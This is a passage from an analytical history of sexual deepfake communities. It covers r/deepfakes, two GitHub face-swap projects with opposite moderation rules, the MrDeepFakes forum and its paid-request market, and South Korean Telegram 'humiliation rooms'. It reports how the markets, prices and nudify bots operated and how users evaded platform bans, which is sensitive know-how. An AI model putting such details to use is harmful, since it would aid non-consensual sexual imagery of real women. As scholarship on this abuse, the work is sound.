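Popova sets aside whether celebrities experience the videos as a violation, because the paper is about what the videos mean to the people who make and watch them. That limit is reasonable, but it can make the care makers took with labels look like more of a concession than it was. Labelling a video as fake addresses deception but not consent. Popova mentions that some fan fiction writers put a notice at the top of a story, asking any celebrity who found it by searching for their own name to "please hit the back button now". That notice doesn't amount to consent, but its writer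 has at least imagined the celebrity reading the story, whereas the labels on the deepfakes were for other viewers.

In *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture*, Suvorova (2022) suggests that deepfake pornography may be fan fiction "just for boys". Women write most fan fiction for other women, and its most popular romantic pairings are between men, whereas men make most deepfake pornography for other men, about women. Suvorova uses the media scholar Henry Jenkins's concept of participatory culture, in which amateurs face few barriers to taking part, encourage one another to share their work, learn informally from experienced members, believe that their contributions matter and feel some social connection.

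The teaching and sharing on r/deepfakes fit this description well. It also helps explain why strangers would spend so much time helping one another for free, as fans have long done, which Cole's account leaves unexplained. The social connection is more doubtful, because most people posted so little.

Suvorova acknowledges that the women have not consented and that celebrities object. But she says the public accepts fan fiction and fears deepfakes because fan fiction has had over a century to become normal, whereas deepfakes are new and hard to detect. Consent seems to me a simpler explanation. Some of the earliest fan fiction was about Sherlock Holmes, who is fictional and cannot object. If novelty is the main problem, people should come to accept sexual deepfakes as they get used to them, but familiarity should make little difference if the problem is consent.

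### Without the forum

Both the technique and the demand existed before 2017. *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Korshunova, Shi and colleagues, 2016) had shown how a neural network could learn someone's appearance from an unsorted collection of photographs and swap that person's face into another picture. CelebFakes had been meeting the demand for fake nudes since about 2011. Yet the wave of abuse began only with r/deepfakes, which suggests that published methods and willing users were not enough to cause it.

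Wider use depended on usable software. According to *Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a set of fake videos for testing detectors, most of the sophisticated research methods never became programs that anyone could use, while a much simpler method with several free versions became the "tool of choice". *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) found videos made with FakeApp in circulation, but could not establish whether anyone was using academic methods such as Korshunova's.

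Someone therefore had to turn research into a working tool and show it to people who wanted it. According to Vice, the user "deepfakes" had done this before r/deepfakes existed, so the first videos depended on the audience CelebFakes provided rather than on the new forum. After he published his network, programmers produced other versions so quickly that an easy-to-use program would probably have appeared within a year or two, whatever Reddit did.

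I suspect that without r/deepfakes the practice would have spread more slowly, because more beginners would have given up and fewer would have found someone to make a video for them. If hobbyists in film effects had released the same program, newcomers might have started by copying their work, though some would certainly have used it to make pornography. The forums for non-sexual clips that survived on Reddit offered something like that alternative, but members who wanted pornography were already setting up elsewhere by the day of the ban.

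## Face-swap software on GitHub: one technique, different house rules

When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, the software its members used was already on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and work on it together. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* describes hobbyist experiments on sites such as GitHub and Discord as one of the two main paths that deepfake activity took after the ban. Of the free face-swap projects that grew from the original user's code, two adopted nearly opposite rules. One bans people from its chat server for even discussing pornography, while the other for years sent users who needed help to MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes.

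Because the two programs work in much the same way, they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of deepfakes, although users chose which project to join.

### Why the makers can't take the code back

Open-source software comes with its source code (the instructions that programmers write) and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Advocates call the freedom to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". Both projects chose the GNU General Public License, which also requires anyone who publishes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

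The makers can stop working on such a program, but they can't withdraw permission from people who already have it. To put later versions under tighter rules, they would need the agreement of everyone who had contributed code, including anonymous contributors. Deleting the project's page wouldn't achieve much either. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 10,383 forks (copies in other people's accounts) of the permissive project. Most are probably untouched, but someone could restart the project from just one of them.

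In *DeepFakes* (2020), Rachel Winter and Anastasia Salter (not the Salter who wrote about Gamergate) examined GitHub's part in the spread of deepfakes. They observed that Reddit and other sites gradually closed or restricted the places where people shared the videos, while the code stayed on GitHub, where anyone could work on it. They concluded that the project's spread to places with little moderation was intentional and let people keep making sexual deepfakes.

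"Intentionally" may claim too much, since programmers normally put open-source code on GitHub. But Winter and Salter identified a real gap, because Reddit's rule covered pictures and a face-swap program contains none. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of how sites that host AI models police them, describes GitHub's difficulty with such software. In 2018 GitHub seems to have required people to log in to download one early face-swap program, and it dropped the requirement in 2019. That year it quickly removed copies of a program whose only function was to undress women in photographs, but several copies were online in autumn 2023, either reposted or never removed.

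### A culture that both projects share

Newton and Stanfill studied face-swap projects on GitHub and found what they call toxic geek masculinity, hidden behind abstraction and a focus on technology. They attribute it to open source's male-centred culture and meritocratic ideals. They identify five themes, and other research and reporting provide an example of each.

Their first theme is the abstraction of human subjects. In the permissive project's chat room, a user asked how to handle frames where something blocked a pornographic performer's face. Another member answered by quoting a guide on "obstructions", according to Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’*. Neither mentioned the performer except as an image-editing problem.

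One of the permissive project's developers disassociated it from porn when he told Vice, "we've never been affiliated with pornography". But the project's page linked to MrDeepFakes at the time, and Vice had seen chats in which the developer helped people who were plainly making sexual deepfakes.

The best example of selective self-presentation comes from Winter and Salter's research, as recounted in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Some programmers created anonymous second accounts to work on an early face-swap project, evidently because they expected their colleagues to disapprove. Such anonymity is unusual on GitHub, where work on a popular project brings status. More than 45,000 users had marked this project as a favourite by autumn 2023.

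The online listing for an academic paper about the permissive software named the operator of MrDeepFakes as an author. A researcher who worked on the paper told Vice that the operator had contributed a lot by running "a huge forum" about the software. By that standard, teaching people to use the program counted as a contribution, regardless of what they made with it.

Indifference to harm appeared in the strict project as well as the permissive one. A leader of the strict project said he wouldn't "feel particularly bad" if someone used his software for something he disagreed with, because he wasn't naive. He said he would mind if such a video spread widely with the project's name attached.

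If both projects shared this culture, the culture can't explain why their rules differed. A case study of face-swap projects also doesn't show that meritocratic ideals cause the indifference. Many other open-source projects have the same ideals and few women, and comparing the face-swap projects with some of them would test the claim better.

### How the strict project's members saw their responsibility

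*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with eleven people from an unnamed face-swap project with a "Safe For Work" policy. They included developers, testers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and they typically had two years' experience with the project. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, and its leaders helped write the invitation to take part. The interviewees therefore probably think more carefully about misuse than most people who work on such software.

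The project's public statement recommends the software for political commentary, art and learning about AI, and refuses support for non-consensual uses. Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes* reproduces a similar statement. That statement rules out changing faces without consent, and its writers say they are "very troubled" by past misuse.

Leaders disagreed about where the rules had come from. One said that those in charge "just all happened to be in the same place". Another said the statements were a response to trouble with technology companies. After press reports connected the project with sexual deepfakes, Google had dropped it from search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page, and a leader also worked with the company to clear pornographic images from old discussions. The companies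 therefore deserve part of the credit for the strict rules.

Interviewees often spoke as if the licence prevented them from acting. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who lamented his lack of control had helped choose the licence.

The leaders had discussed building in a filter against pornography, or a watermark to identify a video as fake. They decided against restrictions because anyone could read the code and take them out. One leader also expected somebody to publish a fork without the filter, and users to follow it to a place with no ethical rules or moderators. Other members objected on moral grounds that forcing restrictions on people would mean interfering with their computers.

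Refusing to help had none of these drawbacks. Making a convincing face-swap was hard enough that beginners wanted advice, as the many technical questions on r/deepfakes had shown, and the leaders controlled the places where people gave it. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one of them said. Some members described this as a decision about how to spend their own unpaid time. This is consistent with open-source principles, which give people the right to run a program but don't entitle them to free help with it.

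The refusal covered all pornography, even when the people in it had consented. One leader explained that the face in a video might belong to someone's willing wife or to a neighbour's child, and that he wasn't going to investigate which.

The same leaders acknowledged that they could not stop anyone from downloading the program, and that people with sexual aims could keep quiet about them. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, the error logs he used to find and fix bugs. He tried not to read those details. Although the project refused to advise people who made pornography, he didn't ban these users, because their reports helped him improve the software.

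Members also disagreed about what was wrong with the practice. Several spoke of consent with great respect, but others thought it was acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent as long as nobody else saw it. They could all follow the chat room's rule without agreeing on the reason for it.

One interviewee thought the leaders had given up on technical restrictions too soon. People who want pornography "just want the end result", he said, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, even if very good programmers could remove it. He was probably right about the typical user working alone, but one good programmer can remove a restriction for everybody else. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that members of MrDeepFakes got round protections that developers had built into their tools.

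### The project that sent its users to MrDeepFakes

The permissive project began in 2018 as a fork of an earlier face-swap program, according to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*. It became the favourite of people who made polished videos, including some with Hollywood clients. According to its page, more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with it, but Vice could not verify this figure.

Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links from that page to MrDeepFakes, which the page recommended for technical help and discussion. Users went to MrDeepFakes for the main guide to the software and for ready-made collections of face pictures. The page openly called the site "the biggest NSFW [not safe for work] English community".

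Many people came to the project from YouTube. Timmerman and colleagues searched there for "deepfake tutorial" and sampled thirty videos. Seventeen of them (56.7%) linked directly to one of two face-swap tools by the permissive project's developer. Videos that linked to or mentioned the tools had 86.6% of all the views in the sample. Mainstream sites offered little help. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, the researchers found only fifteen questions about the main tool, nine of them unanswered.

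Someone who wanted to put a friend's face into a film scene thus had a practical reason to visit a forum attached to a pornographic site. Vice got from a video about a celebrated Tom Cruise impersonation to MrDeepFakes in two clicks. Newcomers would find sexual deepfakes next to the instructions, which could well have normalised the deepfakes for some of them. Timmerman and colleagues counted links and views, but nobody has published figures for how many viewers followed the links or what they did afterwards.

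At least one member of the permissive project's Discord server objected, saying in September 2021 that having the largest deepfake pornography site next to the main guide "seems like sorta encouragement". Another member replied with a promise to make much more deepfake pornography "just because of your opinion". A moderator in the strict project's chat room would have banned the second member.

Members of the permissive project behaved differently on Discord and Telegram. Discord prohibits sexual deepfakes and often closes groups that share them, so members didn't post explicit material there. In the project's channel on Telegram, which had no such rule, they shared their attempts freely and offered to make videos for cryptocurrency. Since the Discord server had grown out of the Telegram channel, Discord's rules are the most likely reason for the difference in what members shared. There is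 no sign that the rules also affected what they made.

### Are the makers responsible?

The most common defence in both projects was that they make a tool and only its users can misuse it. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees compared blaming the project to blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture, and others mentioned Photoshop. A developer of the permissive project told Vice that how people used the tool was "not our responsibility".

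Face-swapping has good uses in film and satire, and a programmer can't know what strangers will do with published code. But Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faulty software from harms caused by people using working software to hurt others. Open code helps with faults because anyone can inspect it. One interviewee contrasted it with a closed face-swap app whose developer had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Inspection doesn't prevent harmful use, because anyone can take the working code and nobody else can see what they make with it.

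Ding and Suresh reject the idea that the tools are neutral. They note that a policy against pornography does not technically prevent anyone from making it, and they argue that some technologies are malicious in themselves because developers built them solely to make these images. This argument works well against undressing programs but is weaker against face-swappers, because their code is the same whether or not the person in the video has agreed.

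Some interviewees said that if they stopped building the software, others would build it, so stopping could only delay it. Even if that is true, a delay has some value for the women who would otherwise have been targeted in the meantime. Every contributor to every project could also make this argument, so it would excuse them all.

Another defence of publishing the software, made in the permissive project's 2020 paper, is that it would make people more aware of faked videos and give researchers material for building detectors. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), which relied on published code for its own experiment, partly agrees but adds that openness must come with responsibility. This defence is weak for sexual deepfakes, because they cause harm even when nobody is fooled. In *Position*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues found that the most cited technical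 work on deepfakes almost entirely ignores sexual images and concentrates on telling real from fake, so the benefits of openness have gone mainly to people worried about deception.

None of these defences covers the links to MrDeepFakes. Programmers who publish a face-swapper can plausibly claim not to know what strangers will do with it, unless they also recommend a sexual deepfake site for lessons. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher who worked for a company co-founded by the maker of the Tom Cruise videos, accepted that the "tool" argument was true on one level but still called the developer's association with such sites "abhorrent". The developer who spoke to Vice defended the links by saying that the forum had the most complete guide, which people had assembled over years, but the guide could be copied to another site.

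GitHub eventually adopted a similar rule. Its *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) prohibits projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making non-consensual intimate images. In the public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff said general-purpose tools could stay and that they would consider a project's context and how its makers described its purpose. One commenter asked whether kitchen knives would be next, and several found this approach too vague.

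The permissive project's developer joined the discussion after GitHub told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes. He protested that the links led only to the forum and called the policy a witch hunt. He also said he would give his new face-swapping method only to paying customers, which would deprive researchers of examples for training detectors. GitHub staff replied that they wanted him to keep his work public and asked for only a few changes. The project's page no longer has the links, and its owner closed the project to further changes on 13 November 2024.

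### Less abuse, or abuse with other software?

The strict rules worked within the project that had them. The project used the same technique and had many beginners who needed help, but it didn't become a place to learn how to make sexual deepfakes. Ease of use can't explain that, so the comparison is evidence against the simplest form of the tool explanation.

It is much less clear that the rules reduced the number of sexual deepfakes overall. Widder and colleagues write that the leaders' efforts were "having clear effects", but their evidence is that users thought the developers were probably doing all they could. This shows that members approved of the policy, but not what happened to the people the project turned away.

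Those people could download the permissive software for free and ask for help at MrDeepFakes, where Han and colleagues found that 4,666 of 8,198 forum threads (57%) were in the section on tools for making videos. A refusal probably delayed a determined person by only a few hours. Some casual users may have given up, and a few may have reconsidered what they were doing. Overall, refusals probably reduced misuse slightly and moved much of it elsewhere, though this is a judgement from the circumstances, not a measurement.

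A higher rate of abuse among the permissive project's users wouldn't show that its rules caused the abuse either. People who wanted to make pornography had good reason to choose the project that would help them, and that alone could explain the difference. The permissive software also had a reputation for better results, which would attract users of every kind. And the two projects faced unequal pressure from companies. The strict project's leaders complained that GitHub had restricted them but not their rival, even though the rival linked to a pornographic site.

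Private records may contain better evidence. The strict project's moderators know whom they banned for requesting help with pornography. If researchers could, with proper safeguards, match those accounts to later activity on MrDeepFakes, they could estimate how many people moved there. Some would have changed their usernames, so the estimate would be a minimum.

The strict project's crash reports could also be useful, because they reveal some pornographic uses by people who never asked for help. If the proportion of such reports fell after the leaders introduced their rules, that would suggest fewer people were using that program for pornography. Researchers would then need similar figures from the permissive project to see whether its share had risen.

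GitHub's order to remove the links offers a cleaner test. Records of how new members reached MrDeepFakes would show how many came from the project's page, and whether total registrations fell after the links were removed or people found the forum another way. Researchers would still have to account for the spread of newer image models and adapters over the same period.

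## MrDeepFakes: a community with its own rules, market and excuses, 2018 to 2025

The oldest posts on MrDeepFakes date from 15 February 2018, eight days after Reddit closed r/deepfakes. The new site combined a video library, where anyone could watch sexual deepfakes, with a forum where members asked for technical help, swapped collections of face pictures, commissioned videos and argued about whether any of this was wrong. Reddit's moderators had worked under a company's rules, but the staff of MrDeepFakes wrote their own. Those rules, and how staff applied them, are good evidence of what a deepfake community accepts when no larger platform supervises it.

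### A small forum with a huge audience

The site's survival was in doubt at first. In August 2018 a member listed the companies that had banned deepfakes, noted that another deepfake site had just closed, and feared that one more setback would end the pornographic side of the hobby. Timmerman and colleagues, who collected the forum's posts up to August 2021, found that activity settled at about 725 posts a month from 2020 onwards. That was less than a tenth of the activity on r/deepfakes in January 2018.

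The site's popularity grew rapidly from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes also rose. By November 2023, when Han and colleagues finished collecting their data, 1,880 users had uploaded about 43,000 videos, which had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The forum had some 611,000 registered accounts, but they added little discussion. The difference between the two studies' post totals works out to roughly 650 posts a month in the period between them, slightly fewer than before, although some older posts may have disappeared in the meantime.

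MrDeepFakes had a small active community and a very large audience. Even among the uploaders, 657 people supplied over 95% of the videos. The term "toxic technoculture" suits the people who taught, traded and argued on the forum, but it fits the audience less well because someone can watch a video without any interest in the software behind it.

People who did post usually wanted help. About 81% of question threads received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Accounts less than 45 days old started 39% of question threads. Members could exchange thanks and small talk, which Stack Overflow discourages. Han and colleagues think this welcome probably helped the site grow. Some of the welcome was also salesmanship, since experienced members offered private tuition alongside their free guides.

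The forum also helped members respond to outside pressure. In May 2022 Google banned people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets users run programs on Google's computers. Many members had relied on it because they lacked a powerful computer. They soon shared ways round the ban, and some asked others to discuss these only in private so that Google would not find out. Han and colleagues conclude that such measures make deepfakes harder to produce but don't stop the most determined makers. They studied forum posts, so they could not tell how many people gave up.

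Han and colleagues identified 3,803 people in the videos. They looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often, who accounted for over 95% of the videos, and found that 95.3% were women. Just over a third were American and 11% were South Korean. Only 43 were political figures.

The sexual deepfakes on MrDeepFakes were mostly of women, and a shortage of men's face pictures doesn't explain this. Timmerman and colleagues counted 455 people whose "facesets", or collections of face pictures for training the software, members had discussed on the forum by August 2021, and 31.2% of them were men. Men's facesets were scarcer, and some may have been for non-sexual videos, but members could have made far more sexual deepfakes of men than they did. The software works on any face, so the choice of women came from the people making and requesting the videos.

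### What members condemned and what they excused

Timmerman and colleagues read 148 threads from the forum's discussion section to find out what members thought of the practice. A vocal group said it was unethical to make pornography of someone who had not agreed to it. They argued that it was wrong to put a person's likeness in a situation the person would reject.

Other members gave five recurring justifications, one of which was that deepfakes do no direct harm. One member defined violence as physical injury and concluded that a video could not be violent. This definition leaves out every harm that isn't physical. CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) quotes a YouTuber whom its reporters found among the site's targets. She called the experience "quite violating" and said that people in such images often suffer psychological and reputational harm.

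Some members called deepfakes a new art form, and claimed that people had also first used clay modelling and cave painting for pornography. Others said deepfakes were nothing new, because people had been pasting faces onto other bodies in photographs for decades. These views are hard to reconcile, and neither deals with consent.

Another member wrote that they would be "thrilled" if someone found them attractive enough to deepfake. This comes closer to addressing consent, but the member could consent only for themselves, and nobody had asked the women in the videos.

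The remaining justification was demand, which conveniently let makers hold the audience responsible for a video's purpose and themselves only for its quality. One maker said that people wanted porn, and described themselves as "just in it for the tech and learning". The original "deepfakes" user had said much the same about himself.

Members were much more united about fraud. In every conversation that Timmerman and colleagues found on the subject, members opposed using deepfakes to deceive or defraud people, and some supported limits on the technology for that reason. They gave moral arguments but also worried that fraud would bring stricter laws. One person who described drawing up rules for the site gave two examples of harm: defamation and portraying a deepfake as real.

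Members also understood the importance of permission when it suited them to ask for it. Makers complained when people reposted their videos without asking, though at least one member replied that the makers hadn't had permission to use the faces either. When someone asked for a deepfake of themselves, according to Han and colleagues, a moderator warned that some creators would want proof of identity and that nothing could stop the finished video from spreading elsewhere. The moderator plainly knew what it means to lose control of a sexual image, yet moderated a site with 43,000 sexual deepfakes.

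Members could treat sexual deepfakes as normal and still keep their ordinary ideas about lying, theft and privacy, as long as they did not apply those ideas to the women in the videos. A researcher who measured general callousness on the forum, for example by counting hateful words, could easily have missed this selective ethics.

Members of MrDeepFakes kept making excuses for sexual deepfakes, which suggests that the practice was not fully normal even there. But these arguments took up less of the conversation than they had on r/deepfakes. General discussion, which includes ethics and law, fell from 19.8% of comments on r/deepfakes to 4% on MrDeepFakes. In the marketplace, only about four of the 263 requests that Han and colleagues coded mentioned ethics.

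People don't usually debate morality while placing an order, which explains some of that last figure. Much of the rest may be because people who had doubts in early 2018 had little reason to follow the others to a site devoted to pornography, so the argument may have faded when they left.

The discussion threads also cannot show how common each opinion was. Timmerman and colleagues give no counts for the five justifications, and their data predate the site's years of fastest growth. Their advertisement for paid interviews with makers was viewed more than 250 times, but only two people responded and only one was interviewed. Members distrusted outsiders. They advised one another on hiding their identities, expected other companies to ban them, and read warnings from the forum's leaders about talking to journalists. Almost everything known about their opinions therefore comes from their public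 posts to one another in English. The forum also had Russian and French sections, which might have differed.

### Rules that staff seldom enforced

MrDeepFakes presented itself as a site for celebrity deepfakes. Its rules required a celebrity to have more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people they looked up (14%) fell far below this threshold, including 29 with no online presence at all. Two uploaders posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders who had little or no following on social media.

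The true share could be higher or lower. Han and colleagues checked only the half of the people who appeared most often, and the rest may well be more obscure. But some women may have deleted their accounts after appearing in deepfakes, perhaps because of them.

Strict enforcement would have protected the newsreaders, but not most of the women shown on the site, because the threshold allowed members to use a woman without her consent if she was famous enough.

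The rules also banned videos that showed celebrities "in a negative manner", with rape, abuse and humiliation as examples. Searches for related terms found 1,017 videos, or 2.4% of the total. The count is rough because some of the terms can describe consensual scenes and uploaders could avoid using them. The rule's wording is more revealing than the count, because staff evidently did not think that pornography made without a woman's consent already showed her in a negative manner.

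Marketplace rules required buyers to name the person they wanted depicted, and that person had to be a celebrity. About 11% of the coded requests named nobody. Eight said that the person was not a celebrity, including one for a girl the buyer liked and one for the buyer's partner. Verified creators responded to both, and the buyer who asked for a deepfake of his or her partner later thanked the seller for the result. CBC also found that creators took requests for deepfakes of partners and wives.

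Moderators did not remove the two requests or rebuke the buyers. They also left up another request that appeared to seek sexual images of children, which the site prohibited. Nobody replied to it publicly.

Staff were more careful about authorship. To become a "verified creator", and so earn money through the site, a member had to describe their methods, show that they had the necessary materials and have at least three videos in good standing. Only 488 members had passed. The check established that applicants had made their own videos but did not cover whether the people in them had agreed. As in geek masculinity more generally, status came from technical skill. Verified creators were also exempt from the moderation that administrators said all other uploads went through.

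Two of the verified creators who answered paid requests were also moderators. They would have lost potential customers by enforcing the rules strictly, which may be one reason they didn't, although there is no record of how staff made such decisions.

### The trade in custom videos

Members of r/deepfakes had posted about seven offers a month to pay for a video. The paid request section on MrDeepFakes had 70 threads in August 2021 alone. By November 2023, Han and colleagues counted 830 threads offering payment and 411 asking for free videos. About 95% of the paid requests received a reply. The median wait was 16 hours, compared with five days for the free requests. Nearly all the paid requests were for sexual videos.

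How fast this market grew is unclear because two studies' counts conflict. Han and colleagues report that public requests more than tripled after 2021. But Timmerman and colleagues had counted 448 paid threads by August 2021, which suggests that the total less than doubled over roughly the next two years. Members may have deleted old threads in between, which could explain the difference.

Much of the trade also took place in private. Sellers often replied to requests only to say that they had sent a private message, and one seller answered 531 requests. Over 90% of buyers made only one public request, perhaps because they then dealt directly with a seller they trusted. The public threads therefore show what people asked for more reliably than how much they bought.

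The average price of $87.50 is based on only 58 posts in which buyers said what they would pay or sellers said what they would accept. The sums ranged from $1 for a one-minute video to $1,500, a moderator's estimate of what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene that the moderator thought AI could not manage. The $1,500 was therefore not really the price of a deepfake, but a figure that large can raise the average by about $25. The posts also don't show that anyone paid these amounts, although CBC found that some members charged hundreds of dollars for custom videos.

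Moderators and established sellers told buyers to avoid anything under about $50, dismissing such work as "cheapfakes". By 2023 newer programs could produce a simple face-swap from very few pictures, sometimes only one, though members disagreed about whether the results were any good. These programs replaced much of what a skilled maker could offer an undemanding customer, but sellers could still charge for difficult scenes, realistic results and faces that required a lot of preparation. One of the community's leaders complained that AI had made fakes easier to produce but harder to earn money from.

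Verified creators could also take donations and charge $2 to $32 for downloads. About 35% of video descriptions linked to outside sites, and around half of those links led to payment or subscription services, some run by well-known companies. Han and colleagues also found 292 Bitcoin addresses for donations. A fifth of them had received at least $1,000, but the transactions don't show how much of this was for deepfakes.

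### Why buyers said they wanted the videos

Han and colleagues took a random sample of 263 paid requests, and two of the researchers independently coded what each buyer had written. They describe three motives: sexual gratification, power and masculinity, and contributing to the community. In roughly two-thirds of the requests, buyers gave none of these reasons, so the figures cover only the motives that buyers chose to mention.

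Of the requests, 23.7% explicitly mentioned the buyer's own sexual pleasure. Some buyers wrote as if they were close to a woman they had presumably never met. One claimed to love her the way she was, but ordered a video that made her appear to do things she had not done. Such buyers do not fit the usual picture of revenge pornography, in which a former partner wants to hurt someone.

Evidence that buyers wanted power is more anecdotal. One buyer hoped that a deepfake would humble a woman with a big ego, and others fantasised about hurting or punishing their targets. Sellers offered to make these videos, and nobody publicly objected. Han and colleagues interpret this as conformity to a traditional idea of masculinity. That may be right, but they coded only about two requests as attempts to prove masculinity, and sellers who didn't object may have just wanted the money. They coded no request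 as revenge, bullying or blackmail, but people with those aims would have had good reason to conceal them.

The third motive appeared in about 7% of the requests, in which buyers presented the video as something that would benefit other members. Typically, the buyer had looked for videos of a particular woman, found none and offered to commission one. One promised that the result would be very popular. A few requests, ten at most, also treated deepfakes as art. One buyer thought it would be an honour to commission the first such video of a certain woman, and hoped to find an artist with the same vision.

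Han and colleagues call this a new motive because existing accounts of online abuse describe people who want to hurt, silence or coerce a target. These buyers were trying to please an audience and seem to have thought of themselves as generous.

Some of this was probably sales talk. The buyer who spoke of an honour also said they could not afford an extravagant price. A promise of popularity gave sellers a reason to accept less, since videos on the site doubled as advertisements. But buyers presumably used arguments they expected to work, so even insincere appeals to the good of the community suggest that sellers cared about it, or at least liked to hear about it.

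The material members gave away is better evidence. Preparing a good faceset takes a lot of work, yet only two of the 711 threads that shared them asked for payment. Thirty-one of the buyers in the sample offered to supply their own material, and some had filmed musicians at concerts. But when members asked for a new faceset, they received a link to one only 8% of the time, so people were much more willing to share work they had already done than to do more for free.

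A staff member's remark suggests that some of them felt a real obligation to the community. In early 2024, when members asked what a federal ban in the United States would mean, this person replied that it would let them stop without feeling bad about quitting, and give them time for creative hobbies they could share publicly. Han and colleagues paraphrased members' words to protect their identities, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Still, the staff member seems to have felt both loyal to the community and embarrassed by its work, and not to have expected outsiders to see sexual deepfakes as normal, as people on the forum did.

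Popova and Suvorova had already compared deepfake makers with fans, so the motive is newer to the theory of online abuse than to the history of deepfakes. Han and colleagues add that some customers, including people willing to pay, also thought like fans.

People's reasons for making sexual deepfakes affect how much of the harm to attribute to the community. Someone who wants one for private use, or to humiliate a classmate, needs only a tool or a seller. But someone who wants to contribute to a community needs other people who will appreciate the contribution, so the community could cause deepfakes that nobody would otherwise have made, however good the software was.

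On the available figures, that cause is a minor one among buyers. It may be larger among the uploaders, who posted tens of thousands of videos that anyone could watch for free, but Han and colleagues did not code their motives. It is also unclear whether buyers learned this way of thinking on the site. Most posted only one request, and seven said they had joined or first posted to make their request. If the forum influenced them, it must have been mainly through what they read there, much as Rajadesingan and colleagues found with newcomers to political subreddits.

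### The people behind the site

MrDeepFakes was a business that described itself as a "safe-haven without censorship" for people experimenting with deepfakes. In May 2025 CBC, working with the investigative group Bellingcat and the Danish outlets Politiken and TjekDet, identified David Do, a hospital pharmacist near Toronto, as a key figure in running it. The reporters used public records, data from the web and a forensic analysis of the site. They also found that he had spent years discussing how to operate a profitable adult website. Bellingcat (2025) connected several online personas to him.

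Do did not answer CBC's emails. The following week, CBC's *GTA pharmacist allegedly behind deepfake porn site now on leave* (2025) reported that he was no longer at work, according to the head of the hospital network. *Mastermind of Major Deepfake Porn Site Exposed in Canada* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, calls him the site's operator, but its summary is machine-written. CBC's more careful wording leaves open whether others shared control. Its reporters also noted that sharing sexual deepfakes was not a crime in Canada at the time.

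The investigation supports attributing some of the harm to the company behind the site. Volunteers wrote guides and gave away facesets, but somebody had to pay for servers, process payments and decide what to reward. The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* repeats CBC's finding that the site paid creators in cryptocurrency. How much the owners earned is unknown.

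The people who ran the site also had to consider the law. In April 2024 the site began blocking visitors from the United Kingdom, which was planning to outlaw making sexual deepfakes. A staff member told the forum that new laws abroad had made it harder to earn money from deepfakes. These legal and financial concerns may explain the written rules about celebrities and abuse better than moral conviction does, especially since staff enforced the rules loosely.

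MrDeepFakes closed the week CBC named Do, whose name had never appeared on the site. More than 90% of its videos carried the name of the person they depicted, so that viewers could search for her.

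## Telegram rooms in South Korea: deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives

Most of the women on MrDeepFakes were celebrities, many of them South Korean, and the people who made the deepfakes had usually never met them. In 2024 journalists and activists in South Korea exposed chat rooms on Telegram, a messaging service, where members made and shared sexual deepfakes of their classmates, teachers, colleagues and relatives.

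The first major case became public in May 2024. A Seoul National University graduate in his forties had allegedly made and shared deepfakes on Telegram with three other men. The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024) reported 61 victims, including 12 who had attended the same university. In August a reporter for the Hankyoreh, a Seoul newspaper, found dozens more rooms. "Every minute people were uploading photos of girls they knew," she said in an interview carried by Kenya's The Star (2024). Some rooms covered a single university, high school or middle school, and a girl whose pictures came up often might have a room devoted to her.

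Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* reports that organisers set up regional rooms with dozens of smaller rooms beneath them, and that entry links were shared in a separate room of nearly 8,000 members. BOOM's *Deepfake Watch 28* describes a "humiliation room" of 1,932 members with sub-rooms for mothers, sisters and cousins. Fortune (2024) reported that members of another group, which had 1,200 members, shared addresses and student IDs.

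Nobody knows how many people were involved. A list of affected schools spread online in late August and soon had 222 entries, but ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* called such lists unconfirmed. *My body is not your Porn*, a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, later put the number of schools with victims at over 500. Both figures are counts of schools, and each school could have had one victim or dozens.

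### The bot and the humiliation rooms

The best-known figure from the scandal, 227,000, is the number of users of a single Telegram channel. The channel's bot, a program that answers messages automatically, turned a photograph of a woman into a fake nude within about five seconds. The Hankyoreh also reported that the users probably came from many countries.

These 227,000 people may not have been a community. Daum's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn* describes bot channels where only the owners and administrators could post messages, so users had to follow links to other rooms to talk to one another. Users got a few free images, then paid about 50 cents for each one, and some bots rewarded them for inviting others. Such a channel works much like a commercial nudify app. Its membership shows how many people had access to the tool, not how many used it or talked to one another.

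In those other rooms, members practised what Koreans call *jiin neungyok*, or "peer humiliation". They combined sexual images or captions with a real person's name, school, workplace or address, and invited others to join in degrading her. Before the bots existed, participants edited pictures by hand or put obscene captions on ordinary ones. Lee's *Overseas-Made 'Deepfake' Spreading Online... More Sophisticated 'Ji-in Neungyok' Scams* reports that by 2021 some rooms already required an "interview" to join.

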